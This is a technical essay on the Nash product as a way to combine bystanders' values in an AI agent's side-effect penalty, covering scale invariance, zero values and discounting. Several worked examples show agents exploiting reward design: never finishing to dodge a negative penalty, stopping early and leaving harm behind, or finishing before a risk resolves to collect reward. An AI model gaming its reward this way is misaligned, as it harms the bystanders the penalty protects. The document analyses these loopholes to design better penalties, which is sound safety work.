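# The Nash product as a harm penalty for AI agents: zeros, disagreement points and scale invariance

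## Adding bystanders' values to an AI agent's reward

An AI agent that learns from rewards pursues whatever its reward measures, but a reward written for one task leaves out most of what other people care about. A robot that scores points for cooking dinner scores nothing for closing the fridge afterwards. AI safety researchers call the resulting damage a *side effect*. One remedy is to add a *side-effect penalty* to the reward, which depends on how well off the agent's actions leave its *bystanders*, the people or other agents, apart from the AI and its user, whom those actions affect. With two or more bystanders, the penalty has to combine how well off each one is into a single number. A designer can add up these values, use only the lowest, or multiply them. The result of multiplying them is called the *Nash product*, after the mathematician John Nash.

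Unlike the sum and the minimum, the product gives the same ranking of outcomes when all of one person's values are multiplied by ten, so the ranking does not depend on the units used to measure each person's welfare. But the product drops to zero as soon as one bystander's value is zero, gives meaningless results when values are negative, and needs a zero point for each person. Whether its advantage outweighs these weaknesses depends on which values are multiplied.

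### Values, terminal states and discounting

Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, describes the world as a set of *states*. In each state the agent takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state, written V, is the total reward that someone following a given policy can expect to collect from that state onwards. A *value function* gives the value of every state. For a student who wants to bake in a shared kitchen, the value of the kitchen's current state is a forecast of how well the baking will go.

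Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds 7.29 to the value. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward. A *terminal state* is one that the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing further. The cooking robot reaches a terminal state when its job is over, and whatever it has left in the kitchen stays there for the next person.

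### The considerate reward

Parand Alamdari, Toryn Klassen, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and Sheila McIlraith proposed a penalty built on other people's value functions in a 2021 preprint, *Be Considerate*. A peer-reviewed paper with the same main title (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) added experiments in a simulated kitchen. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restated the scheme for agents that work among people with differing values.

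The setting is deliberately simple. The acting agent does its task alone and reaches a terminal state. Only then do the others come in, and they follow fixed policies that the agent can neither control nor pay them to change. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it receives:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is terminal

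Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward and F is a single number summarizing how good s′ is for everyone else. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. They mostly hold α₁ at 1 in their experiments, so from here on "the caring coefficient" means α₂. When α₂ = 0, the agent is oblivious to others. The F term is added, but it works as a penalty because an agent that leaves the bystanders worse off gets a smaller F.

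The agent may not know who the bystanders are or what they want, so Alamdari and colleagues give it a finite set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The functions can belong to different people or be alternative guesses about one person's values. The 2021 preprint does not explain how to obtain a realistic set, which is a large gap if the bystanders are real people.

The published versions of F are these, with s₀ for the state in which the agent started:

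- **Expected value:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average of the values, weighted by probability.
- **Worst case:** F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- **Capped at the start:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), the same average, except that no value counts for more than it was worth at the start.

In a small gridworld experiment, these versions can lead to very different choices. Six agents, each with its own entrance, want to play with one doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. Under the expected value, it leaves the doll near the majority. Under the worst case, it picks the spot that is least bad for the agent with the furthest to walk. Under the capped version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would hurt agent 6 and the cap gives no credit for helping the others. The capped version is closest to the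 ordinary idea of avoiding harm, though Alamdari and colleagues concede that an agent could still cause damage and do just enough good to offset it.

The kitchen experiments test the expected-value version. In one scenario, cooking leaves peanut traces and the next cook has an allergy. An ordinary clean takes one step, and disinfecting takes two. An agent with no added term cleaned nothing, so the next cook could not do the task. Alamdari and colleagues also ran an agent modelled on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and others, with an added term that measures what the agent itself could still do afterwards. That agent took the single cleaning step, which would have been enough for a cook with no allergy, but the next cook still could not do the task. The considerate agent took both steps needed to disinfect.

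In another experiment, from 2021, two agents work at the same time in a workshop with one key, and each step subtracts 1 point. The first agent's reward includes α₂ times whatever the second earns along the way. When α₂ is below about 0.011, the first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the second is locked out and scores −123. Just above that threshold, the first agent returns the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it increases the first agent's total reward once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, and the scores become −33 and −25.

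If F is negative, an agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the expected-value version doesn't have this loophole when there is no discounting, the agent incurs a loss at every step, and some policy is sure to finish. Never finishing then leads to an infinite loss, which is worse than the finite loss from finishing.

That 1/90 also depends on the two agents' points being comparable, which they were in the experiment because both agents' points were steps in the same workshop. With real bystanders this isn't guaranteed. Both the preprint and the conference paper list as a limitation that different agents may collect rewards on very different scales. They suggest correcting for this through the caring coefficients, but add that the right settings may be hard to find.

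### Where the product comes from

Neither the 2021 preprint nor the 2024 restatement defines a Nash product, which would multiply the bystanders' values. Besides the three versions of F, the preprint offers a separate coefficient for each bystander and a rule that looks only at the worst-off one. The 2024 restatement adds a voting method and the generalized Gini rule, which gives larger coefficients to bystanders with lower expected returns. The 2022 paper uses the same three versions of F.

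The group used the product soon afterwards, but for a different purpose. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) define it alongside the sum and the minimum, then train a simulated shop server to share doughnuts among five customers. The server's reward is the sum over customers of log(doughnuts received + 1). Sharing fairly is the server's whole task, so there are no bystanders to protect from the effects of another task. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, uses the product, in the form of a geometric mean, to evaluate policies that affect several people.

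Papers that build directly on the considerate reward still combine the terms by adding them. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) uses it as a baseline, adapted for several robots that act at once, and divides each term by its largest possible size before adding, which is a crude way to handle differences in scale. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, add two terms to the task reward, one against damage and one for empathy, and train an agent that can smash a vat to free someone trapped inside. In one layout, where the rescue required a detour, the agent almost never saved the person when trained with only the damage term added, but did so 99.8% of the time with both.

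The closest proposal in form is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Its agent maximizes people's power, roughly the number of goals each person can attain, combined as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), where I is one person's power in bits and ξ is positive. A person with little power dominates that sum, much as a small factor dominates a product. But the formula is different, and the paper's measure of power cannot go below zero bits, so no one in the model reaches the point where the formula would break down.

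Other AI work uses the Nash product to serve several parties at once. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building Nash or egalitarian welfare into the rewards that train language models. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues trained one collective policy under Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives in 2024. *GTAlign* (2025) combines a user's welfare with the model's own and requires the result to be zero whenever either is zero. All of these concern the parties a system is meant to serve. A side-effect penalty that multiplies bystanders' values does not appear to have been published, and is best treated as an idea borrowed from welfare economics that would go in the considerate reward.

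### The Nash product, its logarithm and its root

In economics the product has a longer history. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) traces it to Nash's work of 1950 and to Kaneko and Nakamura in 1979, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) treats it as the "contractualist" rival to the utilitarian habit of adding up. Economists also have theorems that single it out from other rules. As a version of F it reads:

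F(s′) = V₁(s′) × V₂(s′) × … × Vₙ(s′)

with one factor per bystander, each measured from that person's own zero point. The list of values that a designer subtracts to put the zeros in place is the *disagreement point*, and choosing it is a problem of its own.

Multiplying people's values favours an even split. Two people with 10 points each give a product of 100, while the same 20 points split 19 to 1 give a product of 19. Proportional changes matter, so doubling one person's value doubles the product, whether that value rose from 10 to 20 or from 1 to 2.

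When all values are positive, the *log form* gives the same ranking:

log V₁ + log V₂ + … + log Vₙ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and logarithms increase with their inputs, so the outcome with the highest product also has the highest sum of logs. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) uses this to compare allocations exactly by multiplying fractions. The log form also shows how much the product favours the worse off. A small gain for someone at V adds about 1/V per point to the sum, so it counts five times as much for someone at 2 as for someone at 10. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero, so the proof that a considerate agent will finish its task, which requires F to be finite, doesn't apply there.

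A third form is the *geometric mean*, the n-th root of the product of n values. The root brings the product back to the size of a typical value. For 9 and 4, the product is 36 and the geometric mean is 6. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) presents it alongside the ordinary average and notes that it reduces the influence of people whose values are far above everyone else's.

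Multiplying values instead of adding them can make a large practical difference. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) used the product, called Nash welfare, to pick among groups of learning agents in a simulated orchard game. It added 5 to every value before multiplying. The group with the largest harvest produced 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The group that Nash welfare picked produced 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, and had a Nash welfare of 270. Nash welfare worked poorly in another game, where it picked learners who were equal because they all produced less.

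### Zeros, units and comparisons between people

Whether a sum or product of values is meaningful depends on the scale used to measure them. Length is measured on a *ratio scale*, which means that its zero is meaningful (no length) and only the unit is arbitrary. A plank twice as long as another in metres is therefore also twice as long in feet.

Celsius is an *interval scale*, on which both the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 °F and 50 °F. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. The step from 10 to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

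The Nash product depends on ratios, so each person's values must be on a ratio scale. Values in reinforcement learning aren't necessarily on one. In the peanut kitchen, they are negative step counts, and zero means that a person has nothing left to do. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, points out that the Nash bargaining rule is unaffected by shifts as well as changes of unit. However, the rule achieves this by first subtracting each person's disagreement value.

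An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person's gain, loss or level of welfare is larger than another's. Nurses ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. If a patient goes from 7 to 4, the treatment is probably helping. If one patient reports 7 and another reports 6, concluding that the first is in more pain takes a further judgement, because the two may use the scale differently. Adding people's values requires comparing their gains and losses, and taking the minimum requires comparing their levels.

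The considerate reward implicitly relies on such judgements. In one example, a bystander loses 20 points when someone walks through her garden, and everyone loses 1 point per step. Adding these numbers with equal weights implies that trampling her garden once is just as bad as making somebody else take 20 extra steps.

### Ana and Ben

A hypothetical example helps compare the rules. An AI agent can do nothing or carry out one of four plans, and the result affects two bystanders, Ana and Ben. Their values are on a ratio scale, where zero means the person has nothing left to hope for. The agent is certain of these values.

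| Course of action | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Plan A | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 6 | 39 |
| Plan C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the agent gives Ana's and Ben's value functions a probability of one half each, the expected-value version of F is half the sum, so it ranks the plans the same way. Plan C ranks first, ahead of doing nothing, because Ana's gain of 20 is larger than Ben's loss of 10. The minimum and the product both rank N first and C last.

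Plan A's sum is half a point higher than plan B's, but B has the higher product, 39 to 36. Going from A to B cuts Ana's value by a third and raises Ben's by five eighths, and 2/3 × 13/8 is a little more than 1. B also has the higher minimum, and ranking all five rows by the minimum gives the same order as ranking them by the product. This wouldn't hold for every set of plans. For example, a plan that gave both people 4.5 would have a higher minimum than A but a much lower product, 20.25 to 36.

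Plan D leaves both Ana and Ben with almost nothing, yet the minimum and the product rank it above Plan C, where Ana flourishes. That ranking is hard to defend, because Ben gains only a tenth of a point in the switch from C to D, while Ana loses 29.9.

With N as the starting state, the capped version reduces Ana's 30 under plan C to 10. The totals, before halving, are 20 for N, 13 for A, 12.5 for B, 10 for C and 0.2 for D. A designer who is only worried that C might beat doing nothing can therefore use the cap to prevent that, without multiplying values.

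The comparisons so far only rank the bystanders' outcomes, but the agent adds F to its task reward, so the size of F matters too. Suppose plan A earns the agent 5 more points of task reward than doing nothing, with no discounting. The agent rejects plan A only if the caring coefficient times the drop in F is more than 5. Under the expected value, F drops by 3.5, from 10 to 6.5, so the coefficient has to exceed about 1.4. The threshold is 1.25 under the geometric mean and about 4.9 under the log form, with natural logarithms. Under the plain product, F drops by 64, so a coefficient of 0.08 is enough. The three forms of the product rank the five rows identically, but a coefficient of 1 blocks plan A only under the plain product.

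## Why rescaling one bystander's values does not change the Nash ranking

Ana's and Ben's values are on a ratio scale, so anyone who estimates them has to pick a unit. Halving Ben's unit would double every number in his column. Unlike the sum and the minimum, the Nash product has *scale invariance*, which means that rescaling one person's values alone does not change the ranking of outcomes.

### The algebra

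If we multiply all of Ben's values by a positive number k and leave Ana's unchanged, the product V_Ana(x) × V_Ben(x) is multiplied by k for every outcome x. If x had a larger product than another outcome y, it still does, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by the same positive number doesn't reverse it. The same holds with more bystanders, since k is still a common factor of every product.

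Multiplying one bystander's values V by a positive constant k adds log k to every outcome's total in the log form, because log(k · V) = log k + log V. In the geometric mean of n people's values, it multiplies every outcome's score by k^(1/n). Neither change reorders the outcomes.

Plans A and B from the earlier example show the difference between the rules. Plan A leaves Ana with 9 and Ben with 4, and plan B leaves Ana with 6 and Ben with 6.5. Each cell gives plan A's score first and plan B's second.

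| Units | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 and 12.5 | 4 and 6 | 36 and 39 |
| Ben's numbers doubled | 17 and 19 | 8 and 6 | 72 and 78 |
| Ana's numbers divided by 3 | 7 and 8.5 | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |

Either change switches the leading plan from A to B under the sum, and from B to A under the minimum. For instance, when Ana's numbers shrink to a third, she becomes the worst-off person under both plans, and the minimum favors A because she does better under it. B has the larger product in every row.

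B's product is also about 8% larger than A's in every row, so rescaling preserves the ratios between products as well as their order. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies this to games. The price of anarchy compares the best welfare a group could reach with the welfare it gets when each player acts in their own interest. In one of the paper's games, rescaling a single player's payoffs changes the price of anarchy if welfare is measured as the sum of payoffs, but not if it is measured as the Nash product.

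If Ana's value is on the horizontal axis and Ben's is on the vertical axis, each outcome is the far corner of a rectangle whose area is the product. Changing Ben's unit stretches the page vertically and multiplies every area by the same factor, so the ranking by product stays the same. The minimum is the side of the largest square that fits inside the rectangle, and stretching the page can change which outcome has the largest square. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, use this geometry to criticize the h-index, a measure of academic success with the same weakness. The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, which treats one paper as equal to one citation. They replace the square with a rectangle, but concede that a researcher with a great many rarely cited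 papers can then still score well, and recommend ruling out rectangles of extreme proportions. Similarly, an outcome that gives Ana 90 and Ben 0.4 has the same product as plan A.

The proof requires that a person's zero stay at zero when the unit changes. If a designer first subtracts a reference value, that value has to be rescaled too. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) measures each agent's gain relative to that agent's average utility across the options. Doubling an agent's utilities doubles both the average and the gain, so the proof still holds. Shifting a person's zero, however, can change the ranking.

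### Why other rules fail

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) states scale invariance as an axiom for positive values. Under mild technical assumptions, the Nash ranking is the only one that satisfies this axiom and four other requirements, such as treating everyone alike.

The outcomes (12, 1) and (3, 4) for Ana and Ben both have a product of 12. Dividing Ana's values by 6 and Ben's by 2 turns them into (2, ½) and (½, 2). These are mirror images, so a rule that treats Ana and Ben alike must rank them equally. If the rule is also scale invariant, it must rank the original pair equally too. The same argument works for any two outcomes with the same positive product, because they can always be rescaled into mirror images.

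When one outcome has a larger product than another, we can shrink both of its values in proportion until the products match. The shrunken version then ties with the other outcome but is worse for both people than the original, so the original must rank higher. Any rule for two people that is scale invariant, treats them alike and prefers what is better for both must therefore rank positive outcomes by their product.

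### Trading the product against a task reward

These results apply only to rankings by F alone. The considerate agent adds α₂ · F to its task reward, so the unit used for a bystander's values can affect how the agent ranks outcomes.

Suppose plan A earns the agent a task reward of 10 and plan B earns it 5, with a caring coefficient of 1 and no discounting. If F is the product, A totals 10 + 36 = 46 and B totals 5 + 39 = 44, so the agent picks A. If Ben's values are doubled, A totals 82 and B totals 83, so the agent picks B, even though Ben's situation and the plans are the same. B's lead in the product has grown from 3 to 6, which is more than the 5 points of task reward that B gives up. Multiplying Ben's values by k has the same effect as multiplying the caring coefficient by k.

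The geometric mean has the same problem in a milder form. B's lead is 6.245 − 6 = 0.245 in the original units and grows by the factor √k, so the agent switches to B once k exceeds about 417. An ordinary change of units can be larger than that, since converting kilograms to grams multiplies every number by 1,000.

With the log form, A totals 10 + ln 36 = 13.58 and B totals 5 + ln 39 = 8.66. Doubling Ben's numbers adds ln 2, about 0.69, to both. The totals become 14.28 and 9.36, but the gap stays at 4.92, so the agent still picks A.

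The caring coefficient above which the agent switches from A to B shows how far each form depends on Ben's unit:

| Form of F | Ben's original numbers | Ben's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | never switches | 2.5 |
| Product | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 20.4 | 14.4 |
| Log form | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The log form's threshold is high because B's product is only 8% larger than A's, which is a very small difference on a logarithmic scale. If a designer switched from the product to the log form and kept the old coefficient, the agent would give the bystanders very little weight.

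Alamdari and colleagues consider a version of their reward in which F is the probability that someone else can still carry out a task. They suggest reading the caring coefficient as a budget, the amount of negative reward the agent will accept for the other person's sake. In the log form, this budget means the same thing whatever unit a person's value is measured in. With a coefficient of 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.69 points of task reward to double any one person's value or to stop it from halving. The designer still has to decide how many points a doubling should be worth.

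According to *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the scale invariance of Nash welfare means that designers do not need to tune the relative scales of different rewards. That is true when Nash welfare is the whole objective, as it is in that paper and in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which looks for the policy with the highest geometric mean of several parties' values. It isn't true of a penalty, which is weighed against a task reward outside the product. A designer could include the task reward as another factor in the product. Plan A would then score 10 × 36 = 360 and plan B 5 × 39 = 195, and doubling Ben's numbers would double both scores. But this would make the user another party to a fair division, with the same standing as Ana and Ben, which goes well beyond a penalty for side effects.

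### The added constant and the time of finishing

The log form's invariance to rescaling also has a limit. The considerate agent receives F only when it finishes, so if that takes T steps, discounting reduces the term to γ^T · α₂ · F and the constant added by rescaling to γ^T · α₂ · log k. When γ is below 1, the size of this constant depends on when the agent finishes, so the choice of unit can affect when it stops.

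Suppose the agent has cooked dinner and the state of the kitchen leaves Ana with a value of 9 and Ben with a value of 4. The agent can stop in one step, or it can spend two steps cleaning, which brings both of them back to 10, and stop on the third. Neither option earns more task reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a caring coefficient of 1, stopping at once is worth 0.9 × ln 36 = 3.23 and cleaning first is worth 0.9³ × ln 100 = 3.36, so the agent cleans first.

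Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 raises F by ln 10, about 2.30, in both cases. After discounting, this adds 2.07 to the total for stopping at once but only 1.68 to the total for cleaning first. The totals are then 5.30 and 5.04, so the agent stops at once and leaves the mess for Ana and Ben.

A unit that makes Ben's numbers smaller has the opposite effect. Dividing them by 100 lowers F for the dirty kitchen from 3.58 to −1.02. An agent that can't clean and can wait without penalty would then do best never to finish, even with γ = 1, because never finishing is worth 0. In the original units, it would have finished and received 3.58.

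Engineers sometimes create this effect on purpose. When a simulated agent collects negative rewards at every step, ending the run as early as possible can be a good strategy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mentions one remedy, a termination penalty, which is a fixed deduction for ending the run. Dividing Ben's numbers by 100 amounts to an unintended termination penalty of 4.6 points.

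The constant is harmless when every course of action takes the same number of steps, because discounting then shrinks it equally for all of them. It is also harmless when γ = 1 and the best policy is certain to finish, because the agent then collects the whole constant exactly once. The proof that a considerate agent will finish when every step is penalized also holds for the log form, as long as nobody's value reaches zero.

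Researchers have met a similar problem in *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. The standard method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that over a run of T steps most of these terms cancel, leaving γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s_T is the final state. The agent can't affect the second term. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies the first term as the one that can change the best policy, and credits Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting Φ to zero in every terminal state. A side-effect penalty can't use that remedy because its purpose is to score the terminal state.

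An earlier design by Krakovna and colleagues, which Alamdari and colleagues describe, suggests a better repair. It pays the added term in full at the end and also pays a fraction 1 − γ of it at every step before that. In the considerate reward, the agent would receive γ(1 − γ) · α₂ · F(s′) for each non-terminal state it enters and γ · α₂ · F(s′) for the terminal one. The total weight on the constant log k is then

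α₂ · [(1 − γ)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T] = α₂ · γ

This holds for any T, and with γ below 1 it holds even if the agent never finishes. In the kitchen example, multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 would add 2.07 to both options, so the agent would make the same choice. Krakovna and colleagues had a different reason for the factor. They interpreted it as the probability that the agent ends its current task and switches to another.

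However, the repair changes the agent's objective. The agent is now rewarded for how Ana and Ben would fare at every moment of the task, so making a mess lowers its reward even if it later cleans the mess up.

### Learned values with unknown units

Invariance is most useful when nobody knows the units, which is the normal case for values that a machine has learned. An algorithm can infer a reward function from Ben's behaviour, but *Policy Aggregation* points out that the function explains the behaviour equally well after someone doubles it or adds a constant to it. So we can't tell from the data whether plans A and B leave Ben with 4 and 6.5 or with 8 and 13. That arbitrary choice of scale decides which plan ranks higher under the sum, but it doesn't affect the ranking under the product or the log form. An unknown added constant can still change the product ranking, so *Policy Aggregation*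 counts Nash welfare among the methods that fall short.

With the product, a designer doesn't need a separate caring coefficient for each person to correct for differences in scale, because a coefficient of 2 on Ben's values doubles every plan's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. For the same reason, such a coefficient can't give Ben more weight. To do that, the designer has to raise Ben's value to a power, which in the log form means multiplying its logarithm by a weight. Squaring Ben's values gives plan A a score of 9 × 4² = 144 and plan B a score of 6 × 6.5² = 253.5, which increases B's lead from 8% to 76%. Rescaling Ben's values still can't change the ranking when they are squared.

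When the agent is unsure what Ben wants, rescaling can change the ranking if the agent averages his possible values before multiplying. Suppose it gives equal odds to two value functions for him. The first puts him at 4 under plan A and 6.5 under plan B, and the second puts him at 4 under both. The averages are 4 and 5.25. Multiplied by Ana's 9 and 6, they give 36 for A and 31.5 for B. If the learning algorithm had returned the first function in a unit a tenth the size, with values of 40 and 65, the averages would be 22 and 34.5, and the products would be 198 for A and 207 for B. Averaging two functions assumes that they share a unit, even when both describe the same person. If the agent instead takes the logarithm of each function before averaging, a change of unit adds the same constant to both plans' scores, and A stays ahead.

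Invariance also helps when people report their own values. If the agent ranks plans by the sum, Ben can double his numbers and move the agent from plan A to plan B, which is better for him. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* gives a two-agent example of exploiting a mechanism whose result depends on the raw scale of the reports. Ranking by the product prevents this, but Ben can still gain by misreporting the proportions between his values. If he claims that plan A would leave him with 1 instead of 4, that plan's product drops from 36 to 9.

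## What the product does when one value nears zero

Scale invariance singles out the Nash product only when all values are positive. If any value is zero, the product is zero regardless of the others.

### One person at exactly zero

Plan C leaves Ana with 30 and Ben with 0, so its product is 0. It would still be 0 if Ana got 3,000 or nothing. An agent that ranks outcomes by the product therefore has no reason to spare Ana once Ben is at zero. The log form has the same defect, since every outcome with a zero scores minus infinity. An outcome *Pareto dominates* another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, and economists usually expect a sensible rule to rank it higher. Plan C dominates the outcome in which both get 0, but the two products are equal.

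Plan D, which leaves both people with 0.1, would still beat plan C if Ana's gain under C were a thousand times larger, or if D left each of them with only a billionth of a point.

A zero has the same effect when the agent didn't cause it. Suppose a third bystander, Cal, wants to bake, but the oven broke before the agent arrived, so his value is 0 whatever the agent does. Every plan then has a product of 0, so the agent acts as though its caring coefficient were zero, and Ana and Ben lose their protection. Even in a set of 100 bystanders, one such value is enough to cause this.

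Under the plain product, no gain to Ana can make up for Ben's ruin, but a large enough task reward can. With a caring coefficient of 1 and no discounting, switching from doing nothing to plan C lowers the product by 100, so the agent will ruin Ben for anything over 100 points of task reward. Under the geometric mean, F drops by 10, so anything over 10 points is enough. Only the log form blocks plan C however large the task reward.

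### Counting people before multiplying

Zeros also arise when people share goods that can't be split, such as the furniture in an inheritance. If there is one good and two people want it, every division leaves someone with zero, so every product is 0. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that first finds the largest group of people who can all get something of positive value at the same time. It then picks the division with the highest product within that group, leaving everyone else with nothing. The fair-division website Spliddit adopted this method in 2016.

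To turn this into a ranking of outcomes, a designer can count the people above zero and use the product of their values to separate outcomes with the same count:

| Outcome | People above zero | Product of their values |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (9, 4) | 2 | 36 |
| Plan D (0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.01 |
| Plan C (30, 0) | 1 | 30 |
| Both ruined (0, 0) | 0 | none |

The outcomes are listed best first. Plan C now ranks above ruining both people, so an agent that can't avoid ruining Ben still has a reason to look after Ana. Cal no longer causes a problem either, because he adds nothing to the count under any plan. But D still ranks above C, and the problem gets worse with more people. An outcome that leaves 100 people with 0.1 each ranks above one that leaves 99 people with 10 each and one with 0.

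A tiny change in one person's value can also reverse the ranking. If a variant of plan D leaves Ana with 0.1 and Ben with exactly 0, it has one person above zero, as plan C does, so C wins by 30 to 0.1. If the variant instead gives Ben a millionth of a point, it has two people above zero and wins, even though Ana gets 29.9 points less than under C.

Scale invariance also fails. Plan C and an outcome that leaves Ana with 0 and Ben with 20 each have one person above zero. C wins by 30 to 20, but if Ben's numbers double, it loses by 30 to 40. Caragiannis and colleagues never make this comparison, because when several groups tie for largest, their method takes any one of them and multiplies only within it. They prove that their fairness results hold whichever group it takes. An arbitrary choice is tolerable when dividing furniture, because someone who gets nothing is no worse off than before,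 and Caragiannis and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare in practice. In a side-effect penalty, zero can mean that the agent has ruined someone, and choosing the victim arbitrarily does little to solve the problem.

### Just above zero

Most harm stops short of zero, so the product's behaviour just above it matters more. If Ben's value rises from V to V + h, the log form rises by

log(V + h) − log V = log(1 + h/V)

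For small h, this is about h/V, so each point has a weight of about 1/V. If Ana had 30 and Ben had 0.1, a small gain for Ben would count 300 times as much as the same gain for Ana. The weight grows without limit as V approaches zero, which seems to strongly protect people close to ruin.

The extra weight that the Nash product gives a person near zero protects them less than it seems to, because it applies to each point and they have few points left to lose. Over a large change, only proportions count. Halving one person's value subtracts log 2 from the log of the product, and doubling another's adds it back. Doing nothing, which leaves Ana and Ben with 10 each, therefore ties with (5, 20), (1, 100) and (0.001, 100,000). The agent may push Ana to any level above zero if Ben's value grows by at least the factor by which hers shrinks.

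Caragiannis and colleagues note that when goods are finely divisible, moving from the division with the highest product to any other brings percentage gains that add up to no more than the percentage losses. This reflects the 1/V weight, since h/V is a percentage change. But the property needs a continuous range of options, which an agent with a handful of plans doesn't have. For example, doing nothing might leave Ana and Ben with 10 each, while the only alternative leaves Ana with 5 and Ben with 19. Doing nothing has the higher product, 100 to 95, although under the alternative Ben would gain 90% and Ana would lose only 50%. For large changes, then, the product is stricter than a sum of percentage changes.

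This strictness weakens as the number of bystanders grows. If one of n people keeps only a fraction r of their value, the product stays the same when everyone else's value is multiplied by (1/r)^(1/(n−1)). The table gives the gain each of the others needs.

| Number of bystanders | One person loses half | One person loses 99% | One person keeps a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100-fold | a million-fold |
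| 10 | 8.0% | 67% | 4.6-fold |
| 100 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.46% | 1.4% |

Among 100 people, the product lets the agent take 99% of what one person has if the other 99 each gain about 4.8%. If the agent leaves that person with only a millionth, which is ruin by any ordinary standard, gains of 15% are enough. If everyone starts with equal values, the sum allows either loss for gains of about 1% each. The gains required by the product are therefore about 5 times as large in the first case and 15 times as large in the second. This is an improvement, but the product rules out a loss completely only when it leaves someone with exactly zero, where the required gain becomes infinite.

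The trade would be easier to defend if the loss fell on a different person each time. After 100 rounds, everyone would have had one loss of 99% and 99 gains of 4.8%, and would be back where they started. But someone who has just lost 99% of everything they could expect from the future may not survive the other 99 rounds, and an agent that causes side effects has no particular reason to spread them evenly.

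### A chance of zero

So far the values have been certain. Suppose the agent in the peanut kitchen leaves traces behind and assigns a 1% probability to Ben being allergic. Under plan A, his value is then 0 if he is allergic and 4 if he isn't.

If the agent averages the values before multiplying them, Ben's expected value is 3.96 and the product is 35.64, barely below the original 36. If it takes logarithms before averaging, the score is minus infinity, because 1% of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of zero would give the same result. But if the allergy left Ben with 0.04 instead of 0, the expected log would fall by only 0.046, the same drop as if he were certain to get 3.82.

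Averaging first, however, can favor a policy that leaves one user or the other with nothing every time, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* shows with a coin flip. One policy gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The geometric mean of the expected rewards is 0.5 for the coin flip, so it ranks higher. The paper therefore calculates the welfare of each actual result before averaging, which never gives a higher value than the welfare of the averages. For Ana and Ben, a coin flip between (20, 0) and (0, 20) has expected values of (10, 10) and a product of 100, the same as doing nothing.

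The considerate reward depends on when the coin lands, because the agent receives F for the state in which it finishes. If the coin lands before then, the agent receives 0 whichever way it lands. If the coin lands just afterwards, F is 100, because a value is an expected total and Ana and Ben can each still expect 10 in the final state. They face the same gamble in both cases, but an agent could collect 100 points just by finishing before the coin lands. Taking logarithms of the values doesn't help, because V has already averaged out the risk. A designer would need separate forecasts of how each possible future turns out for each person, which a value function doesn't contain.

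### Errors in small values

Even when nobody's value is zero, the agent has to estimate the values, and an estimation error changes the three forms of the product by very different amounts. The table shows how much F changes if Ana's value is 9 and the estimate of Ben's is off by 0.01.

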